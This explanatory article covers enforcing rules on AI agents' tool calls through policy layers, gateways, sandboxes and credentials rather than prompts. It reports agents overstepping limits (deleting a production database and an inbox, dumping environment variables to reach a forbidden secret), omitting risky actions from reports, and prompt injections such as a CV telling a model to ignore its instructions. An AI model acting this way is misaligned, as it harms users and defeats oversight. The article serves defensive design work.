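# Controlling AI agents' tool calls with rules enforced outside the prompt

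## Agents, tool calls and the points where a call can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model produces only text. When it outputs a tool call, which is a request for an action in an agreed format, the harness carries out the action, such as sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. The harness then returns the result to the model, which can request another action.

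People who deploy agents can restrict them in two ways. They can write a rule into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, such as "never email anyone outside the company." They can also put separate software, called a policy layer, between the tool call and the tool to decide whether the call runs. In the early 1970s, decades before language models, people working on military computer security listed the requirements such a check must meet before anyone can rely on it. Researchers who build policy layers for agents still start from that list.

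### The path of a tool call

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, follow an agent with a small office job: send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, and send it only once. The harness passes the user's request to the model along with a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool accepts. The model may first ask for the report, then for Alice's address, and at some point it writes something like this:

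```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {
    "to": "alice@example.org",
    "subject": "Quarterly report",
    "body": "Revenue rose in two of the four regions."
  }
}
```

The fields are an identifier, a tool name and an input object, as described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." No email is sent until the harness parses the text, finds the function for `send_email` and runs it with the three arguments.

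To run the function, the harness needs a credential, such as an API key or an access token, which proves to the mail server that the sender is allowed to send mail. The credential often gives the agent the same access as its user. *Service policies for AI securables*, documentation from the data-platform company Databricks, warns that an agent inherits everything the user can access. The mail server receives a valid credential and a well-formed message, so it cannot tell whether the call was prompted by the user, a confused model or an outsider's text.

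The tool then returns a result, such as a confirmation or an error. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text, labeled with the call's identifier, and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and normally notifies the developer's application of a call only after the call has finished. A check in the developer's harness would come too late to stop these calls.

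### The Model Context Protocol

An agent that uses mail, a calendar and a customer database needs a connection to each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for such connections, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. MCP's *Architecture overview* distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that a person uses, such as a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across the internet. The host creates one client for each server to carry the messages between them. The client sends `tools/list` to ask what tools the server offers, and `tools/call` to call one by name with its arguments. In July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts don't measure the number of users, but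 because the format is this common, one check can cover many different tools.

MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs, as Microsoft pointed out when it introduced its own policy layer for MCP tools in 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and advises that a human should always be able to deny a call. But whoever writes the client or server has to implement these measures, and a company that connects its agent to somebody else's server can't easily see whether that server's author has done so.

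Since the July 2026 revision of the protocol, HTTP requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a server through which an agent's tool traffic passes) can accept or refuse calls by tool name without reading the message body. The arguments are only in the body unless the server's author marks one to be copied into a header. To enforce a rule about who may receive an email, a gateway therefore usually still has to read the body.

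### Instructions and documents in one context

Before each run of the model, the harness assembles the context, which consists of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, any documents that a search returned, and the results of earlier calls. The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller. Developers train models to give instructions priority over the contents of documents, but any labels marking where the user's words end and a document begins are themselves only tokens in that sequence.

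In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content the model reads, to make the model follow their instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

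The SQL injection in the title is an older attack, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never treats a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no comparable separation between commands and other text, because it only predicts the next token from whatever input it receives. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete remedy for prompt injection.

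In Alice's case, the confidential report might contain an instruction in white type to send the full document to a second address. If the model follows it, it makes a tool call much like the one above, but with another recipient and a longer body. The call parses, and the credential works. Microsoft notes that tool descriptions can also carry such instructions, because they go straight into the model's context. A model can also make the same sort of call without an attacker, by picking the wrong Alice from the address book.

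### Allow, pause, deny

A rule against emailing outside recipients can be put in the prompt or in a policy layer. In the prompt, the rule is part of the model's context and changes which call the model is likely to write. A policy layer applies the rule after the model has written the call. It compares the `to` field with a list, then either passes the call to the mail tool or blocks it. Models sometimes break prompt rules, and a policy layer's list can be wrong.

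The enforcement point is the place in the system where software intercepts the call and the decision takes effect. In Microsoft's version, the question at that point is whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this time. The answer is one of three decisions:

- **Allow**: the call runs.
- **Pause**: the call waits for a person or for another check.
- **Deny**: the call does not run, and the agent usually gets an error message or a reason.

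Products use their own words for these. Databricks has ALLOW, ASK and DENY.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hook is, in the simplest case, a script that Claude Code runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. In the example, the model asks to run the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude Code passes the command to the script as data. The script finds the string `rm -rf` and prints a "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The model carries on and may try something else. The script would miss `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. If the script prints nothing, the call still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission checks.

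Some systems can also alter a call. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, describes an open-source layer in which a policy can transform a message as well as allow it, deny it or ask the user. Databricks' service policies don't change content, except for a built-in check that can blank out card numbers and similar data in model traffic. The policies run both before the tool call and on its result. A check on the result can keep a poisoned web page out of the model's context, but it can't undo something the tool has already done, such as sending an email.

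### Sessions and what the policy layer remembers

The policy layer cannot enforce "only once" by checking each call in isolation, because the second email may be identical to the first. It has to keep session state, which is a record of running totals, the files the agent has read, and the approvals a person has given. A session is the group of actions that share one such record.

Zaharia and colleagues treat a policy as a function. It takes the old state and the new event and returns a decision along with any changes to the state. In symbols,

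$$(d_t, s_{t+1}) = \pi(s_t, e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the call that the agent proposes at step $t$, $s_t$ is the session state at that moment and $d_t$ is the decision. A rule is stateless if $d_t$ depends on $e_t$ alone, and stateful if it depends on $s_t$ as well.

A monitor can allow a command and later deny the same command. In a case from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report file. The monitor allows that too, but records that the file is now sensitive, so it denies the identical upload command when the agent repeats it.

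Someone has to decide where a session starts and ends. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a session identifier that a policy layer could use. The MCP project dropped it in July 2026 so that any copy of a server can answer any request. It suggests that a server that needs continuity should give the model a reference, such as a basket number, to repeat in later calls. That works for a shopping basket but seems a poor basis for a spending cap, since the total would start again from zero if the model left out the reference or supplied a new one. To enforce such a policy, the harness or the gateway has to keep the session's record under an identifier that the model does not control.

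### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to read data they weren't cleared to see, and keeping outsiders out doesn't stop someone with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report on the problem, put the defence at the point where programs run. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user running it may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object they might use, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

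Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. Nobody can tamper with it. An attacker who can change the check can switch it off.
2. Every reference goes through it, with no way around. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

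The GCOS III operating system on the HIS 635 computer, a commercial system of the day, failed this standard on every count. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so some references escaped the check. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had already broken into it.

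With agents, the model takes the place of the suspect program. Shivakumar and colleagues let the agent propose calls and have a monitor check each one before the tool runs; the agent may not change the policy or issue approvals. Sistla and colleagues go further and assume an attacker who controls the agent's actions and knows the whole policy. Under either set of assumptions, the model's reason for writing a call is irrelevant. The timing of the check is important, however. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which checks the requests that programs make to the operating system, contrasts the reference monitor with approaches that observe an event and react afterwards.

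The three requirements are hard to meet. Shivakumar and colleagues concede that the barrier protecting their monitor from tampering by the agent would not isolate arbitrary Python code in the same process. Whether every action goes through the check depends on where the check is placed. *Kairos* (2026) observes that a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tools can check only the actions that the agent declares. A declared action such as "run this script" can open files and network connections that the agent did not declare.

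Current designs have the most trouble meeting the size requirement. Sistla and colleagues prove properties of their policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks the proofs, but the guarantee still depends on the operating system's kernel, a network proxy and the software that traces what each command does. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model to check requests that its prepared profile doesn't cover. Nobody knows how to test a language model completely, so Anderson would presumably have accepted the check's placement but refused to certify it.

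Even a monitor that met all three requirements would enforce only the rules it was given. Shivakumar and colleagues show how easily a rule can allow actions that aren't part of the task. A policy that requires only that the message body be public and the address be Alice's allows any public text, including text unrelated to the report. Requiring the body to come from the tool that extracts the public fields prevents this. But the agent can still run that tool on an attacker's document and send Alice the result, so another rule is needed to restrict where the tool's input comes from.

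## Why a rule in the prompt is not a permission

Writing "never email anyone outside the company" into a prompt takes a minute, and the model will usually comply. A policy layer takes much longer to build, and somebody has to maintain it. The reason to build one anyway is that a permission has to hold even when the model doesn't comply, and a rule in the prompt can't guarantee that.

A permission has to hold regardless of what the requester wants. If Bob has no access to the payroll folder, the file server blocks him no matter how good his reasons are, and it blocks any program running under his account.

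A prompt rule works only by influencing what the model writes. If a rule prevents an email from being sent, it does so because the model didn't write the call to send it. Once the model has written a call, nothing else in the system checks the call against the rule.

The model's output can change for reasons unrelated to whether the action is allowed. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document. The model may be able to finish the user's task only by breaking the rule. It may misread the rule or the situation. In a long session, the harness may drop the rule from the context.

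A model obeys a prompt rule in some share of the cases where the rule applies. Developers can measure that share and can often raise it with better wording or a better model, but they can't know from it whether the model will obey on the next call.

The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that offers bulk discounts only to Platinum customers. If the rule is in the prompt, a customer can claim to be Platinum, and the model has to decide whether to accept the claim. The policy in the post instead takes the customer's tier from an identity token, which the model can't alter. The order quantity still comes from the model's call, so the policy can only reject it if it falls outside the permitted range.

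Policy layers fail too, usually because somebody wrote the wrong rule. But a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same call and session state, so a tester can find the mistake and a programmer can correct it once. A model that has obeyed an instruction 999 times may break it on the next call because an email was worded differently.

### A small failure rate over many calls

Suppose a model breaks a rule on one in every thousand calls to which the rule applies, and that each call is independent of the others. Over 1,000 such calls, which a busy agent might make in a few weeks, the chance of at least one violation is

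$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

With a failure rate of one in ten thousand, the chance is still almost 10%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of input, as customer-service tests by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, illustrate. Their agents completed airline tasks in 74.7% of trials. If every trial had been an independent draw with that chance of success, the agents would have succeeded in all four trials on about 31% of tasks. They did so on 58%, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. (These are failures to complete a task, which can have other causes than a broken rule.)

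When failures cluster like this, the chance of at least one violation is lower than the formula gives. The expected number of violations is still $np$, which is one in the first example. An attacker who finds an input on which the model fails will reuse it rather than sample calls at random, so the average rate is then a poor measure of the risk.

### Prompting compared with enforcement

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a policy layer that checks each proposed tool call against formal rules and a record of what influenced it. They compared FORGE with prompting in several settings.

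In the first, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini could send email and read files classified from unclassified to top secret. Its task was to summarize a document from outside the organization and email the summary. The document contained an injected instruction, presented as a mandatory compliance audit, to send top-secret data to an external address. Although its prompt prohibited leaking data, the agent emailed secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three policy configurations. The agent completed a harmless version of the task every time, with or without FORGE. Enforcement raised the average time per scenario from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

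Five trials of one attack on an older, small model can't establish how often prompt rules fail in general. Even for this setup, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends down to about 48%. The result of zero leaks with FORGE is more reliable than it looks, because it follows from the rules as long as FORGE intercepts every email and labels the files correctly.

The second comparison involved no attacker. MALADE is a multi-agent system that searches US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug labels for evidence linking drugs to health outcomes. An agent was supposed to get approval before requesting label data, and each time one agent delegated work to another, it started a new session that needed its own approval. The agents made 40 unauthorized accesses in 15 trials with prompt instructions alone, and none with FORGE.

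The agents running under FORGE also tried 40 times to get the data without approval. FORGE blocked each attempt and returned a reason, and the agents then registered for approval and tried again. The 15 trials covered three questions, five times each. The agents reached the correct answer in every trial, both with and without FORGE. The blocked attempts and retries raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

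The third comparison used τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under hundreds of lines of company policy. It is the fairest of the three tests because the written policy stayed in the prompt in both conditions and the models were much stronger (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). The researchers translated the policy into formal rules, such as one that stops the agent from adding bags to a booking unless the customer asks for them. They ran each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times per model.

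| Domain and model | Task success, policy in prompt only | Task success, policy in prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| **Airline, average** | **74.7%** | **81.5%** |
| **Retail, average** | **86.3%** | **87.4%** |

Blocking calls can help an agent finish more tasks on this benchmark. A wrong refund or cancellation can make the task a failure, and a denial with a reason gives the model a chance to correct itself before the mistake takes effect. The airline results fit this explanation. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and the success rate in those combinations rose by 31.1 percentage points, which accounts for essentially all of the average gain. However, Gemini did slightly worse on airline tasks (a difference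 of three trials in 200), and the gain on retail tasks was small.

The same counts give a rough idea of how well these models follow a long written policy. In both airline and retail, in about a fifth of the combinations, the model at least once in four trials proposed a call that the formal rules forbade, even though the policy was in its prompt. Some of those calls may have been denied because of errors in translating the policy into formal rules.

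### Failures without an attacker

Conflicting goals are common in ordinary work because things break. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or fetching a dataset, and simulated everyday errors: a missing file, a denied permission, a web page that no longer exists. Nobody was attacking the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors, or about 65%, an agent did something the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as probing websites, weakening security settings or emailing strangers. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports to the user. In 406 successful runs without errors, the researchers found only one action of medium severity and none of high.

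In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file containing a secret value. It searched the machine and learned from a log of administrator commands that it could run such commands itself. Instead of asking the user, it printed all the system's environment variables, which included the secret value and the researchers' own OpenAI key. It then reported the secret value. Because it never opened the file, it would not technically have broken a rule against opening it. A policy layer that guarded only the file's path would not have caught this either.

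The 65% figure has three limitations. A language model graded the runs, and a second model that graded a sample agreed with it 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown. The coding agents in the study also had full access to the file system and the command line. Most importantly, the study measured unsafe ways of recovering from an error, not whether agents break a written rule. It is still relevant to prompt rules because an obstacle to the task is often enough to make a model take actions the user never asked for.

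Two incidents from 2026 did involve written instructions. In both, it matters whether the instruction was still in the model's context.

In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the agent was running in the code editor Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume. The agent's access token allowed it to do anything, and the old Railway interface it called had no confirmation step and didn't apply Railway's usual delay on deletions. Railway later restored the data from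 separate disaster backups and added the delay to that interface.

The relevant rules were probably in the agent's context. When Jeremy Crane, the founder, confronted the agent, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. Crane said the quoted rules matched Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. But a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what shaped its earlier output. The quoted rule also names git commands, which manage versions of code, while the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. A person would see that the rule's purpose covers both, though its literal wording does not. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

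In the February case, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on her Mac mini to review her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, included the words "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting her email anyway. She messaged it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune.

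Yue said that her original instruction was lost during compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The same workflow had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. It is unclear whether the model had read her later messages when it wrote the next commands. The agent may also have had a conflicting goal. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files, but she told another user that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

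Lambert (2026) argues in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that a confirmation step in the harness would have stopped both incidents. That seems right for Yue's inbox, because compaction can't erase a check that runs in ordinary code. In the PocketOS case, it depends on whether the agent's request to Railway would have passed through the check.

### What Vassilev's proof shows

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents a proof that better guardrails can't stop every malicious prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev is a scientist, summarizes the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the work in May 2026.

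The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits," where $x$ is a prompt that a policy forbids. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, since an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. So the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

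Now suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some $x$. Then one could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt. This program consists of a fixed amount of code, $c$ bits, plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For large $n$,

$$c+\log_2 n < n,$$

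so a program shorter than $n$ bits outputs $x$, which contradicts the statement. No checker can therefore verify such a statement once $n$ is large enough, even though many of them are true.

The checker can't establish the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but which no prompt would evade. The practical claim that attackers keep finding ways around filters on language is well supported, but by successful attacks rather than by this proof.

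Vassilev evidently means the result to cover policy layers, since his list of guardrails includes approval workflows and policy engines. But a rule that compares the `to` field of an email with a list of addresses gives a definite answer for every possible call. A clever prompt may get the model to write a forbidden call, but the theorem doesn't show that the call can get past this comparison. The prompt can still lead the model to write a harmful call that the rules permit. And if the policy layer uses a second model to judge whether a message looks safe, that judgment is again right only some of the time.

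NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Blocking tool calls in software is one way to limit the damage.

### Better models, and what prompt rules are good for

Models have become much better at following instructions, and a current frontier model might well ignore the fake compliance audit that fooled GPT-4.1-mini. Palumbo and colleagues left out the telecom part of τ²-Bench because the best published score on it already exceeded 98%. Serious failures can also be very rare. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude reached the open internet when it shouldn't have. Those six runs still led to break-ins at three organizations.

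More capable models aren't necessarily safer. Among the OpenAI models that Jha and colleagues tested, five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behavior became more common as the models became more capable, including probing websites and getting around access restrictions. Giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't help. Their evidence for the trend is limited because they ran far fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. Accidental deletions have also continued with newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes one case. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes in September. People also give better models longer tasks and wider access. If $p$ falls by a factor of ten while $n$ grows by the same factor, the expected number of violations doesn't change.

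The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm one failure does. If the rule is "keep replies under 200 words," one breach in a hundred is a nuisance, but if the rule protects a company's only copy of its data, one in a hundred thousand may be too many.

Prompt rules still suit much of what developers want from an agent. Lambert uses them for style and to nudge the model. Tone, the order in which to try things, and when to ask a clarifying question are hard to express as conditions on a tool call.

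Rules in the prompt also work well alongside enforcement. An agent that knows the limits wastes less time on calls that the policy layer will deny, such as MALADE's 40 blocked attempts. Prompting can also reduce successful attacks. When Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a benchmark of prompt injections, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%. It also raised the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 56.9% to 72.5%. That is a large benefit for a few extra lines of text, but about one attack in seven still succeeded.

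## Placing the check so that every call passes through it

A policy layer can stop only the calls that reach it. In October 2026, Markus Eisele described in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* a hook he had written to reject any edit outside two source folders. He asked a coding agent to change how a small web application responds to one request. The agent made the change correctly and updated the test, but neither edit went through the hook, because Eisele had attached it to the tool that writes whole files and the agent used one that applies patches. These edits were harmless, but the hook would have missed a forbidden edit in the same way. He extended it to four editing tools, which still left out shell commands.

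A check close to the model has more information about the task, such as the conversation and what the agent has read, but more actions can take effect without passing through it. A check close to the file or the database covers more routes but has less information about the reason for the request.

### The possible enforcement points

| Where the check runs | What it can inspect | What it misses | Who could change it | If it fails |
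|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Tool name and arguments, sometimes the conversation | Tools without the hook; effects of code that a tool runs | The developer, the user, or any program that can edit the harness's settings | Depends on the harness; the call may go ahead |
| Wrapper around several harnesses | Calls and results of every agent launched through it, with their history | Agents launched outside it; effects of code that a tool runs | Whoever operates the wrapper's server | Depends on the wrapper; it should stop the session |
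| Gateway for tool traffic | Calls to the tools behind it and the caller's identity | The harness's built-in tools; direct connections | The gateway's administrator | Calls through it stop; other routes stay open |
| The tool's own server | The full request and the service's own records | What the agent read or did elsewhere | The service's operator, often another company | An outage stops requests; a missing check lets every valid request run |
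| Operating system or network | Files, programs and connections, including those of scripts | The task and the meaning of the data | The machine's or network's administrator | A broken proxy stops traffic if there is no other route; a sandbox that doesn't start may leave code unconfined |
| The tool's credential | Who is asking and for which operation | Whether the operation fits the task | Whoever issues the credential | An expired one stops requests; one that is too broad permits too much |

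A hook in the harness is the easiest check to add, and it can immediately tell the agent why a call was refused. Adaptive's vendor documentation, *Governance & observability*, treats its harness hook as advisory. A central service makes the binding decision, and a connector checks the command again right before it runs. That last check also covers commands that didn't pass through the central service.

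Developers can also intercept calls without relying on each harness to offer a hook. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) modifies the software libraries through which programs call a model, so that each tool call in the model's reply waits until a separate gateway decides whether to allow it. This works with 14 agent frameworks but doesn't cover calls made outside the modified libraries.

Omnigent wraps the whole harness, so a company whose engineers use Claude Code, Codex and their own agents doesn't have to write each rule several times. Zaharia and Uhlenhuth write in *Introducing Omnigent* that one interface can cover them all because every harness takes in messages and files and outputs text and tool calls. A runner puts each agent in a sandboxed session, and a server applies the policies. The policies don't cover an engineer who starts Claude Code directly. In the managed version, which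 is in beta, Databricks supports only the built-in policies.

A gateway checks every call to the tools behind it, whichever harness makes it. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has offered policies at its gateway as a generally available feature since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security teams can set the rules without changing the agent's code. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit similarly sits between an MCP client and its tool servers.

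The check doesn't cover calls that take another route. AgentCore's rules about session history don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in another account or region, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. If requests pass through a component the customer runs, that component must also forward a token that ties them to the session. In April 2026 Microsoft listed unregistered tool servers as only partly covered.

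A check on the tool's own server can use facts that no other check has, such as whether the shop has already refunded an order, and it applies to every caller. Railway's delay on deletions, which it extended after the PocketOS incident, is a protection of this kind. But the company running the agent often doesn't control the server. Yuan and colleagues assume that tools can't be relied on to check calls themselves.

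An operating-system sandbox restricts a program and whatever that program starts, so it covers actions that don't appear in any tool call. But it works with file paths and network addresses, so it can't distinguish a public report from a merger plan in the same folder. Limiting a credential often requires no new software because the service already checks the credential. If the token is read-only, the service rejects a deletion request wherever it comes from.

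### Two conditions for a guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE guarantees an agent follows its policy if two conditions hold. *Complete mediation*, which Anderson also required, means that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect. *Faithful observation* means that the rules receive true facts, including what the action is, who requested it and what influenced it.

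If $D_a$ is the set of facts about an action $a$, and $\mathrm{Eval}(P, D_a)$ is everything that follows from those facts under the policy $P$, then

$$\mathrm{Deny}(a) \in \mathrm{Eval}(P, D_a) \;\Rightarrow\; a \text{ does not run}.$$

Without complete mediation, some actions run before the monitor checks them against the policy. The monitor also needs faithful observation, because otherwise it applies the policy correctly but to inaccurate information about the situation.

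FORGE intercepts calls at the point where an agent framework passes them to tools, and in two common Python libraries for web requests. It guarantees nothing about code that reaches the network in other ways. In tests with prompt injections, the few attacks that succeeded did so through the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE wasn't set up to intercept. Sending text can also be harmful, so an inventory of the agent's actions has to include it.

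To supply true facts, FORGE keeps a graph of which messages and results may have influenced each action. A missing link is dangerous because a rule against emailing secrets won't apply if the graph doesn't connect the email to the secret file. Palumbo and colleagues consider extra links safe because they lead to more blocking, which is true for rules that forbid an action because of something in its history. But if a rule requires something in the history, such as an approval, a false link could let through a call that nobody approved.

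Facts can also arrive too late for the check to use them, so FORGE delays each decision until the graph includes everything that led to the call. It can still miss events if a tool starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't record their messages separately.

It also matters where the check gets its facts. FORGE's policy engine verifies the caller's certificate or token itself, so the agent's software can't just claim to be someone else. In another case, the researchers let a coding agent publish code only after a security scan had passed. The rule uses the scanner's output, not the agent's report of it, although a flaw the scanner misses will still get through. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit, warns that a compromised agent could alter the facts if the software supplying them runs in the agent's own process. It recommends a separate process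 or signed facts where security matters most.

### Tools that run code

The arguments of `send_email` describe nearly the whole effect of the call, but a tool that runs code may receive only `python build.py`. The effect of that call depends on the contents of the file, the libraries it loads and the data it reads. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no checker can determine what every program will do, and a check on this call may not have the program's text.

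The rule about publishing code is limited because it recognizes the action by the text of the command the agent sends to the terminal. Palumbo and colleagues say prompt injection can't bypass the rule, since it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. This is true of the commands the rule recognizes, but a command's text doesn't show everything that the programs it starts will do.

Limiting what any code can do, whatever the command, is more reliable than extending a list of forbidden commands, which won't solve the problem. A sandbox can expose only the project folder and force all network traffic through a proxy, a program that can inspect and refuse requests. A narrow credential limits what remote services will accept. If a script's token covers only one code repository, a bug in the script can't damage the others.

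It's better still if the agent never has the credential. Zaharia and Uhlenhuth describe how Omnigent's proxy can add a GitHub token to approved requests, so the agent never sees the token. FORGE can also add credentials to approved web requests. A request that bypasses the check then arrives without a credential, and the service rejects it.

This works only if the agent can't reach another copy of the credential. An agent in *Agent Meltdowns*, for example, found an OpenAI key in the environment variables. It also doesn't help with services that need no credential, so network limits are still needed to keep data from leaving.

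Credentials should also expire. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* notes that the toolkit doesn't revoke them between tasks. An agent that received an email token for one task still has it during the next, when an attacker may be in control. Microsoft suggests short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager.

Argument checks are needed alongside sandboxes and credentials. An agent with permission to edit a project can ruin it without leaving the sandbox, and a valid payment token doesn't show that the amount is right. Microsoft describes its toolkit as middleware within an application and recommends containers, network rules and access management beneath it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorizes them, and says that the harness doesn't remove the need for secure tools.

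Sometimes the layers are incompatible. Databricks tells customers not to use its agent sandbox in a workspace that uses the company's serverless egress controls, which restrict outgoing traffic.

### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

Sinha and Zaharia, in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, asked an agent to turn off the Omnigent policy that had just blocked it. The agent couldn't, because of three properties of the system:

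1. The agent has a tool to browse policies and a tool to add one, but no tool to remove, edit or disable one.
2. A new policy takes effect only after a person approves it.
3. When policies disagree, any denial wins.

Because a denial overrides any "allow", a permissive new policy can't cancel an existing block, even if a person carelessly approves the policy. Requiring approval for new policies is still useful, since a needless denial could stop legitimate work. Policies that pause a call for a person's approval need similar protection, because the denial rule alone wouldn't stop an added "allow" from overriding them.

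Other systems resolve conflicts between rules differently. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems, a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global denial, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. Only administrators can create hooks, and the system logs every override. This makes exceptions convenient, but one faulty hook can cancel the rules below it. The Agent Governance Toolkit's draft applies the highest-priority rule by default and offers "any denial wins" as an option.

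Omnigent's three properties concern what the agent can do with the tools Omnigent gives it. The host system must protect the server's program files, the stored session state and the account of the person who approves changes. If the agent can run commands as the same user on the same machine, the operating system must block its access to all of these. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that lets an agent change the policy itself or the monitor's process.

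The safest arrangement is to run the policy server on another machine, or at least under another user account, and to collect approvals somewhere the agent can't click. If the rules are stored in folders where the agent works, file permissions should stop it from editing them. Eisele, for example, kept his hook and its configuration in the project folder, and Microsoft's toolkit can load policies from the agent's working folders.

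### Failing closed and failing open

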